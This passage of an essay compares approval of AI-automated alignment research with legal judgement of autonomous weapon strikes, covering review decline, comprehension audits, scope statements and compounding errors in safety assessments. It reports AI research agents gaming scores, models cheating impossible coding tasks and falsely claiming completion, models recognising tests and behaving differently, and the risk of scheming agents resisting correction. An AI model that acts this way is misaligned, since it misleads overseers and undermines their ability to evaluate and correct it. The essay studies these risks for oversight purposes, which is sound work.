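Even so, lawyers who define an attack in war are grouping events that already have a time and place. If a commander calls a week of fighting one attack, critics can point to the separate explosions. Critics who think a company has approved too much research at once have nothing as definite to point to. A rule can still require someone to decide at a set moment, most likely when research is published, code is merged or a training run starts.

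Editors and referees have long judged papers before publication. Inside a company their review comes too late, because the team head's colleagues will train a model with the method well before a paper appears, if one ever does.

Merging, the step at which a change enters the shared code, comes earlier. The software records it, and a company can require a second person to review the change first. Bodkin and colleagues examined how well this check still works in open-source AI projects. They counted pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for merging, in 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

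The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code per quarter by the end. Among merged requests without detectable AI use, the share that another person had reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate. For requests with traceable AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate. For accounts that merged at least 300 requests in a quarter, the share of requests reviewed by people fell from about half in 2024 to less than 30% by 2026, though the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

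The figures have limits. Open-source projects differ from company laboratories, the researchers could detect only some AI use, and they defined the high-volume accounts by volume alone. The comment rate would also fall if changes became longer while reviewers wrote as much as before. Even so, reviewers approved most requests, and each approval covered code they had discussed less, which is close to what Article 36 feared would happen to attacks.

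Much of this is a problem of speed, and reviewers with more time could examine the work more carefully. But a merge reviewer mainly checks whether the code does what its author intended, and the code for the team head's method could be flawless even if the finding were false.

Starting a large training run is the step in research that most resembles an attack. Such runs are expensive, they have a date, and somebody has to commit the computers. Mistakes at this point are also serious. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in a trained model may go undetected and that removing them means training again. But the approval covers too much, because a run may draw on hundreds of earlier findings about data, settings and tests, and the person who approves it accepts them all at once.

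A company could borrow Article 51's limit and rule that approving a run does not approve the separate findings behind it, so somebody has to judge each finding beforehand. This seems sensible, but it requires a list of the findings the run depends on, which is hard to compile when findings build on one another. The rule would also miss findings that influence the company in other ways, such as a test result that persuades it to release a model.

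### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They point out that Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude "leads" covers tasks in which a person supervises and approves the output, which does not require understanding it. Joshua Clymer and colleagues had called the criteria for meaningful approval unclear in 2025. Bodkin and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the people responsible can explain the work.

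Their unit is the *contribution*, a meaningful piece of research and development that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It may be a completed experiment with its conclusions, a change to how the company trains models, or a new dataset. It can be any size and may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it the AI did.

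The definition suits research better than a check at merging does because it includes beliefs. An agent's finding that changes what the company thinks about deception is a contribution even if nobody has merged any code. The definition still assumes that someone directed the work and accepted the results. The team head did so for the new method, but it may be hard to name anyone who did so for a setting that one team's agent picked up from another team's report.

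The auditors would preferably be outsiders with extensive access to the laboratory. They would choose contributions at random, for their importance or novelty, or because of signs that people are reviewing less. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, so most contributions are never audited. In this respect an audit is more like an inspection of commanders than like the judgement a commander must make about every attack.

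The auditors first study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must disclose anything they learned only after making the contribution. Follow-up questions are essential. In the fictional case of the automatic queue, the team described its design well, and the gap emerged only when the auditor asked to see where the software excluded the unfinished trials.

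Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one responsible person must be able to answer. The required depth varies:

- *Deep understanding* applies to the design, the behaviour of the code, and the process by which the team made its decisions.
- *Familiarity* is enough for the key findings and the analysis of the results.
- *Limited* understanding is acceptable for the model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, where contributors need not know more than the field does.

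The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. A single critical gap means a failure. The laboratory must then pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team closes the gap and the auditors verify the fix. An appeal does not lift the pause. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failure, which should make it easier for them to admit what they don't know.

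No laboratory has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. They concede that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were ineffective.

If neither the team head nor anyone else on her team had read the code behind the method, the audit would very likely reveal this. Given enough time to read the code, she could probably pass the audit. But whether the deception is gone is a question about the causes of the model's behaviour, where the audit's requirements are lowest. Bodkin and colleagues state that errors of scientific judgement are not failures of comprehension. In their second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test that gave an odd result, discards the first result, and admits under questioning that nothing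 justifies this. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. An officer who discounted a report of civilians in the square, and could not say why, would have failed in her duty under Article 57 however well she understood the drone.

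## Limits on where, when and on what the approved thing can act

The officer does not know which vehicles her drone will hit, but she has limited it in advance to at most three strikes, all on armoured vehicles inside the square and within ninety minutes. These four limits match measure B in the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS. They are the most concrete part of the weapons standard, and the team head has no comparable limits on the finding she approved.

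### Target, area, duration and number

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the difficulty with autonomous weapons arises because their surroundings trigger them. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. She makes her legal judgement at the start, based on assumptions about the area that must stay true until the weapon stops. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack begins at activation, because from that moment anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not found it yet.

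Limits help keep the assumptions behind an approval true. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature, so a commander can reasonably expect it to be a lawful target for as long as the weapon operates. A bridge is a military objective only while it serves one side's forces, so a weapon that targets bridges needs someone to control the area in real time. The target profile also has to be narrow. Engineers can build one from heat, weight, speed, electromagnetic signals or images, but a vehicle gives off much the same heat after its crew has decided to surrender.

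Like Article 36, Boulanin and colleagues hold that greater mobility and longer operation generally make a weapon less predictable. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a civilian vehicle the drone would mistake for armour turns up in each square kilometre of open farmland once every thousand hours on average. The officer's square covers 16 square kilometres for an hour and a half, or 24 square-kilometre-hours, so she should expect 0.024 such vehicles. If they turn up independently of one another, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.024), or about 2.4%. If the drone instead had a square twenty kilometres on a side for twelve hours, in the same kind of farmland, the expected number would rise to 4.8 and the chance of at least one to more than 99%.

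The rate of one per thousand hours represents the complexity of the environment. In a town it might be ten times higher, which would raise the risk even in the small square to about 21%. This is why Article 36 compared areas and periods only between environments of equal complexity. A commander may have more control during a week over empty sea than during ten minutes over a market.

The limit on the number of strikes caps the damage, since the drone can fire at most three times however badly its software performs, but it does not make a first mistake less likely. Boulanin and colleagues expect a user to know the type and number of munitions for a similar reason.

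The officer can also trade one limit against another. Boulanin and colleagues recommend offsetting a weapon's long operating time with a narrower target profile, a smaller area and fail-safe mechanisms. Limits set beforehand matter most if the enemy jams the radio link, because the officer can no longer watch or recall the drone, but the square and the ninety minutes still apply. She can also change the surroundings. Navies declare exclusion zones for civilian ships, and armies put up barriers and warning signs. Signs and fences around landmines failed to protect civilians, and most states banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty.

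The limits make the officer's judgement possible by reducing the number of things that could happen until she can think about most of them. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the limits do not replace that judgement.

### Copying, expiry and strangers

The team head's method for reducing deception is a few pages of text and some code. She can try to apply the same four limits to it.

- **Number.** The drone has only so many warheads. The method works as well on the hundredth model as on the first, and copying it costs almost nothing.
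- **Duration.** After ninety minutes the drone stops. The method will still be in the shared code, or in somebody's notes, when everyone who remembers the experiments has left.
- **Area.** The company can keep the files on its own computers, but the idea may fit in two sentences, and an engineer who changes jobs takes it along. If the company publishes the method, the users will be mostly people the team head never meets.
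- **Target type.** She can write that the method is for language models of a certain size. Nothing in the method prevents someone from using it on a different kind of model.

With some effort, a company could do better than this by restricting who may read the report or by requiring a fresh approval every year, as some organisations do with their technical standards. Such rules are worth having, but they bind only the people subject to them, and a reader who has only the file cannot tell from it whether the finding is out of date. The officer's limits are built into the drone, so they apply whether or not the person beside the road knows about them.

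Restricting the agent does not limit the effects of its findings. The team head can confine its experiments to one group of computers for one week, which is a sensible precaution against accidents during the research, but the finding can still have effects after the week ends. Limits on a drone also limit its effects, because its strikes happen where the drone is.

Whoever approves a finding would therefore have to anticipate the effects of its uses, and most of those uses do not exist when she approves it. Her own company might use the method on its next model, and another company might use it on a model that gives medical advice. A third group might ignore the method and take only the agent's test questions, as a general measure of whether models lie. The December text would ban an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A similar ban on findings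 would stop nearly all research, including useful research.

More time before approval would let the team head imagine more uses, but she still could not list them all. This is a structural difference in the strict sense, because it would be just as large if the research had taken ten years.

### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science argued about a version of this problem in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner reasoned that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would demand much better evidence about the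 drug. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

The officer can do what Rudner requires. If she is wrong about the square, the harm is roughly what three warheads can do there in ninety minutes, and the law requires her to weigh that harm against the military advantage.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that there is usually no single measure of how serious a mistake about a scientific hypothesis would be. The same hypothesis bears on many different choices, and a mistake does little harm in some and a great deal in others. He therefore thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Whoever faces a particular decision should then combine the probability with what is at stake in that decision.

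Suppose, in the research case, that the evidence makes it 80% likely that the method removes deception. A user gains *B* if it works and loses *C* by trusting a dishonest model if it doesn't, so using it is worthwhile when the probability that it works is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). A shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours may lose about as much from a failure as it gains from a success, so its threshold is about 50% and it should use the method. A hospital where a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good has a threshold of 99% and should not. Both decisions are right, and the team head can't convey both by signing the report.

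Jeffrey's proposal in effect moves the judgement from the finding to each use, just as the law of war makes an officer judge each attack. It requires every user to have the probability, understand it and know their own stakes. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a second claim about one's confidence. This answer seems right to the extent that the number comes straight from the evidence.

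Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the tissue was borderline. Someone who worries more about missing a danger than about needless regulation will tend to count a doubtful case as a tumour. Such choices are already part of the data before anyone calculates a probability, and a later user cannot easily remove them.

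The agent's report starts with a rate of nine deceptive answers per hundred. A person or program decided whether evasive answers counted as deceptive. A lenient rule would make it easier for the rate to fall to zero, and it might suit the shop but be bad for the hospital. Giving them only a probability of 80% would hide the choice of rule from both.

Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists, like anyone else whose actions might hurt people, are responsible for the consequences of error that they can reasonably foresee. A physicist studying fission in 1939 could have foreseen the atomic bomb, but one studying the neutron in 1932 could not. On this view, the team head does not have to know every use of the method, but she does have to consider her company's next model, her colleagues' habit of copying each other's settings, and perhaps publication.

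Reasonable foresight is a fair standard for blaming the team head, but it is weaker as a means of control, because the uses she could not foresee still happen. The officer's limits mostly prevent events the officer has not thought about, such as a strike on a village thirty kilometres away. Reasonable foresight excuses the team head from responsibility for the equivalent event without making it any less likely.

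In *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication* (2015), Stephen John argues that findings scientists announce to the public should instead meet fixed, high standards of evidence that do not vary with the expected consequences of error, because public audiences are too varied for any one set of stakes to fit. This suits a journal, and a company could adopt the same rule for anything it releases. But the shop would then have to wait for evidence that only the hospital needs. Existing methods also cannot meet that standard for the claim that matters most to the team head, that the deception is gone and not merely absent from the tests.

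### Scope statements and the August 2026 paper

Even if the team head cannot restrict where a finding is used, she can write down where it holds. A scope statement lists the models, tests and conditions for which the evidence supports a finding, and good papers include one in some form. Like the officer's map of the square, the statement sets out limits, but no mechanism enforces them as one does for the drone.

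*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a useful example of how much such a statement achieves, because its subject is close to the invented research case and its scope is unusually explicit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten alignment failures, which are unwanted model behaviours. The failures included deception, jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because someone has disguised it), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and power seeking. For each failure, the agents worked on one small model with openly available weights and about two to seven billion parameters.

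Five agents worked on a failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, so it could not adjust the explanation afterwards. A second AI system read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score, and posted the result where the other agents could build on it.

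For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the distance to perfection the method had covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents optimised three to five benchmarks per failure, and their score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed, so a method that left one benchmark at its starting point scored zero. One more benchmark per failure was hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues also checked general ability with three tests, covering college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's, so a method that slightly reduced ability could pass.

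The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On almost every failure, they did better in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through multi-turn adversarial conversations. In a side experiment, agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised. So if the tests in the report from the team head's agent all came from one source, the drop from nine to none is weak evidence about anything beyond that source.

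Chen and colleagues found modest cheating. Their monitor confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had simply resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. The 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which they chose their own direction.

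Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The agents could test and revise their ideas repeatedly, while the researchers had no chance to improve theirs after a test. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues present the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

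According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. The same summary gives the agents' best method a lead of only 20% over the best human proposal. The first comparison will leave readers with a much stronger impression of the agents' advantage than the second.

### What the scope statement leaves open

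Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also note that the benchmarks are only stand-ins for real use, that the methods may have harmed abilities the three tests do not cover, and that stronger researchers with more time might have done better than the 28. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. New or very rare failures have no benchmark for the agents to optimise against.

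The title also became narrower. On the day of release, the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The third version of the paper drops "Reliably" from the title and describes the failures as "Well-characterized". The abstract had limited its conclusion to well-characterised failures from the start, so the title now matches it. Smaller changes also narrowed the claims. The abstract now describes the people's methods as "one-shot", and a passage that had called the benchmark "objective" and the human judge "fallible" now refers only to evaluations specified in advance. The blog version reported that the methods preserved general ability, which the later version changes to "largely preserves".

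The authors deserve credit for these corrections, but the corrections reach only people who read the later version. Anyone who cited the paper in its first days has the broader title in their own text, which Chen and colleagues cannot edit. Anthropic, where two of the three authors did the work, dropped the qualification when it announced the paper. Its summary describes fixes that worked "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than the abstract makes in either version.

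The scope covers the most consequential use least. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours the agent found a set of some 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for Petri, the test that nobody had optimised for in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. In its summary, Anthropic calls the training set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, and gives its caveats about narrow measurements further down the page.

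Anthropic has released the code so that others can use it to align their own models. Those users may well train larger models than any in the study, and many will put them through long further training, which nobody tested. They can read the study's limits and still decide to go ahead, perhaps with good reason.

A company could make part of a scope statement work more like the officer's square. Its training software could block the use of a method on models outside the tested size range until a person approved the exception and recorded the reason. This would catch careless reuse inside the company, including cases where a setting becomes the default without anyone deciding that it should. It would cover only the conditions that someone had thought to write down, and it would not stop an engineer elsewhere from reimplementing the method from the paper.

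## How errors add up

The team head approved one finding, but her company will combine it with many others when it decides whether the next model is safe. Some of these findings depend on each other, so that one is sound only if another is. Separate strikes usually do not. If the drone hits a tractor on Monday, that does not make a strike on a tank column unlawful on Tuesday. The same error rate and the same amount of checking therefore have different effects in the two cases.

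### Separate strikes and dependent findings

If an army carries out 100 separate strikes, each with a 5% chance of being wrongful, an average of five will be wrongful. If officers examine half of the strikes beforehand and stop every wrongful one among them, the average falls to 2.5. Each check prevents an average of 0.05 wrongful strikes, regardless of how many strikes officers have already checked.

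Suppose the company's conclusion about its next model depends on 20 findings, each with a 5% chance of being false. Assume the errors are independent, so a mistake in one finding doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, about 36%. If reviewers check ten findings and correct any errors, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. Checking 18 raises it to 0.95², about 90%.

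| Share checked | Wrongful strikes per 100, on average | Chance that all 20 findings are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 36% |
| Half | 2.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 90% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

A company's first ten checks add 24 percentage points and its last ten add 40, so checking half its findings gets it only 24 of the 64 points available. An army that checks half its strikes gets half the possible benefit. Spot checks are therefore more useful to an army than to a company.

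Individually, the findings are no worse than the strikes. On average one of the 20 is false, and checking half of them halves that to 0.5. The disadvantage arises because the conclusion needs all 20 to be true, so its size depends on how the company builds its argument. If the same findings formed two separate arguments of ten, either of which would be enough, the chance that at least one argument had no false findings would be 1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰)², or about 84%, before any checking.

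The 36% is the chance that the argument holds up, not the chance that the model is safe, because a conclusion can be true even when one of its supports is false. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they examined all 20 findings and caught four in five of the errors, each finding would still have a 1% chance of being false, and the chance that all were sound would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A perfect review of only half the findings would raise that chance to about 60%.

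Given enough time, reviewers could check everything. As long as the errors are independent, the laboratory's disadvantage is therefore due to speed.

### Strikes that combine

The harm from strikes doesn't simply add up either. One wrongful strike on a neutral ship could bring another country into the war, which would do far more harm than the damage to the ship. Strikes that seem acceptable one at a time can also do great harm together. A city with four electricity substations may manage after losing one, but losing all four may stop its water pumps and hospitals from working.

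If any wrongful strike would start a wider war, the army would need all 100 to be right. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, and checking half of the strikes raises it only to about 8%. The same arithmetic applies to the 20 findings, but less severely. If only one wrongful strike in a hundred would start a wider war, the risk is about 4.9% with no checks and 2.5% with half of the strikes checked, so checking half again cuts the risk roughly in half. The objection is therefore strongest where a single mistake would probably cause a disaster, such as near the forces of a nuclear power, and spot checks would be inadequate there for weapons too.

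Someone who judges each engagement separately can miss the harm that several cause together, as with the substations. But a planner can find the substations, and the hospitals that depend on them, on a map before the first strike. In research, though, the link between two findings may be an assumption that neither report mentions.

### One assumption behind many findings

Suppose that all 20 findings come from tests of the model's behaviour and assume that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case none of the findings holds. Before any checks, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9 × 0.36, or about 32%. Reviewers then read the code, repeat the experiments and correct every mistake they find. Checking all 20 findings this way raises the chance to 90%. More checks of this kind cannot raise it further,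 because the repeated experiments rely on the same assumption, so somebody has to examine the assumption itself.

Shared errors are sometimes preferable to independent ones. If the whole 5% error rate came from a single common cause, the 20 findings would be true or false together, and all of them would be sound 95% of the time, compared with 36% if the errors were independent. But a check that relied on the same cause could not raise that 95%. Drones that run the same software can share an error too. They would still average five wrongful strikes in 100, but those strikes might all happen in one afternoon.

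The assumption about tests is a real concern. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview during tests and found signs that the model had recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. When the company suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. The effect was small, but it could bias any finding that relies on behavioural tests, probably including the one about deceptive answers.

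### Overall safety assessments

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They set aside the possibility that an AI system might sabotage the research, which is the source of much of the worry about it.

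One plan is for today's agents and human researchers to work out together how to align the next, more capable agent. They combine many separate findings into an overall safety assessment, a judgement on whether an AI system is safe, expressed here as the probability that the next agent is not scheming. This probability should be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 agents given a 99% chance of not scheming really are not scheming. The assessment may be a formal document, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. If it is good enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

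The assessments therefore form a chain too. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an agent, and the errors were independent, the chance of five generations without such a mistake would be about 77%.

Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success, as they do for a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence.

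An overall safety assessment requires at least two judgements of this kind. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on models deliberately made misaligned. They must then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. To combine the results, somebody must also judge how far they could all be wrong for the same reason.

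### Why the errors are systematic

Developers train agents partly on human approval. This rewards good research when reviewers judge it well, but when their judgement is consistently wrong, it rewards work that appeals to the same misjudgement. Training also makes the mistakes that reviewers notice less common, but does little about the ones they miss.

Suppose an agent makes errors in ten of every hundred reports, and reviewers catch eight of those ten. After more training on the reviewers' feedback, it makes errors in only three, and they catch one. The agent has improved, but two bad reports in every hundred still get past the reviewers. If they judge reliability by how many errors they find, they will be more confident than they should be.

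Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why reviewers may miss an agent's errors. Agents make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Future alignment methods might also depend on arguments that people cannot follow. And once agents design the measures as well as optimise against them, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that uses it.

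Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence about current systems that the models' developers published in April 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both models now have successors, and impossible tasks give a model an unusually strong incentive to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Their argument concerns harder tasks, where nobody has a reliable answer to compare with the agent's, so these figures support it only indirectly.

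### Ten papers and a thousand

Even if every finding is correct, the overall assessment can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by the current agent, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant behaves like a character that training selected from the many the model learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

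To use invented numbers, suppose the company begins with a 50% probability that the new agent is scheming. If the theory is right, a paper always comes out favourable when the agent is not scheming, and half the time when it is scheming. After ten independent papers, all favourable, the probability of scheming is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

There might also be a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every paper would come out favourable whatever the agent was like. The chance of ten favourable papers about a scheming agent would then be 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the probability that the agent is scheming would be 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. This is more than ninety times the figure the company would get by treating the papers as independent. Another ninety papers that relied on the same theory would lower the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage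 point.

No agent in this example tried to mislead anyone, and each paper may contain an honest account of its own uncertainty. The company made its mistake when it combined the papers.

A careful reader might notice that ten papers share a theory. A thousand papers have 499,500 pairs to compare, and comparing every pair can still miss a connection. For example, when two coins are tossed, there are three facts to know: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Research papers can be connected in the same way, so that no two of them seem related although the group is. The connections can also change suddenly. If many papers assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, they all fail together once a model learns to do it.

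Lermen estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about a hundred million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth as much. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of review, because most of the output would be working notes that no reviewer needs to read in full. An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, but then the company would have to trust its choice.

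With more time, reviewers could read the thousand papers and list the theories and datasets the papers have in common, but they would still miss any assumption that they shared with the agents and had never thought to question. More time would therefore not remove all of the difference between strikes and findings.

### How similar AI errors are

People also share assumptions, as the physicists did, but Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, thinks the problem would be worse in automated research. In a comment reproduced on his page for *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, he argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field staffed by one model, or by a few closely related ones, would lose much of that variety.

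Using models from several companies might make errors more independent, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

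Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If the team head asked a second AI system to check the agent's report, that system might likewise accept errors it would have made itself.

Models can agree on wrong answers without sharing a deep flaw, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations need similar caution, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

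In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, as it would if they depended on the same missing knowledge. Ali detected no such pattern when drawing each answer from a model independently. A pattern did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed, the number that fixes the model's chance choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. A laboratory could easily remove that source of shared error by varying seeds and prompts, but this would not help with a factual error that the model repeats in every run. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from research.

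### Independent evidence and correction by use

The best defence against a shared assumption is evidence that does not depend on it. Suppose the company has its ten papers and a 9% probability of scheming, then adds an eleventh study that is equally informative whether or not the persona theory is right. If the study's result is favourable, and such a result is half as likely when the agent is scheming, the probability falls to about 5%. Another ninety papers of the old kind would lower it far less. A company that wants a reliable assessment should therefore put some of its effort into different methods, even if each is less impressive than the method its agents are best at.

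It is hard to know which lines of evidence are independent. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which uncertainties affect which others so that probability estimates can account for the connections. These help only with connections that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. The new studies would be scored by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. This would make the reading manageable, but if the original research shared a false assumption, the new studies could score well by repeating it.

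Another reply is to give agents only work whose results somebody can measure. Anthropic cited the paper's argument when it explained why the research in the study by Chen and colleagues was comparatively safe to automate. It chose failures that have public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, over problems that are hard to supervise. This addresses much of the worry about individual results, but someone still has to decide what good scores on ten failures show about the whole model.

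Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is also more hopeful about empirical work, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science. Readers who know that some AI-written research is bad, but not which parts, can also give all of it less weight, so the result may be slow progress more than false confidence. That is plausible for ordinary readers, but a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a reason to be less skeptical of the research.

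Normal science has succeeded partly because later work exposes mistakes. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, for example, led physicists to abandon the aether. If the team head's method fails, another team may notice when its own model starts deceiving testers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such correction works in most fields, though less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They doubt it will work for an overall safety assessment, because the error would come to light when the misaligned system is deployed. By then the system may be able to do catastrophic harm or, as Lermen fears, to resist being corrected or replaced.

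Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives a reason for more optimism. Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects automated researchers to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, so safeguards can develop alongside them. If he is right, an early mistake would probably involve a system only slightly more capable than one people already understand, and the company could learn from it. Even with small steps, though, a false belief about how models behave in tests could pass from one assessment to the next for several generations, leading evaluators to wrongly clear increasingly capable systems.

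## How harm is noticed and traced to its cause

Later work can correct a false finding only if someone notices a problem and traces it to that finding. The same goes for a wrongful strike. If the officer's drone hits a farmer's tractor, it leaves a burnt tractor in a field and a family waiting for the farmer. If the team head's method has merely taught the next model to behave well in tests, some users will believe false things the model tells them, but there will be no such visible evidence of harm.

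### What a camera shows after a strike

Armed forces check their strikes through battle damage assessment, which United States doctrine divides into three steps. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, usually from video or satellite images. They then judge whether the target still works, and finally how the damage affects the larger system it belongs to, such as an air defence network. Commanders use the assessment to decide whether to strike again. Because the assessment concerns the target, it can correctly record that a building was destroyed without establishing who was inside.

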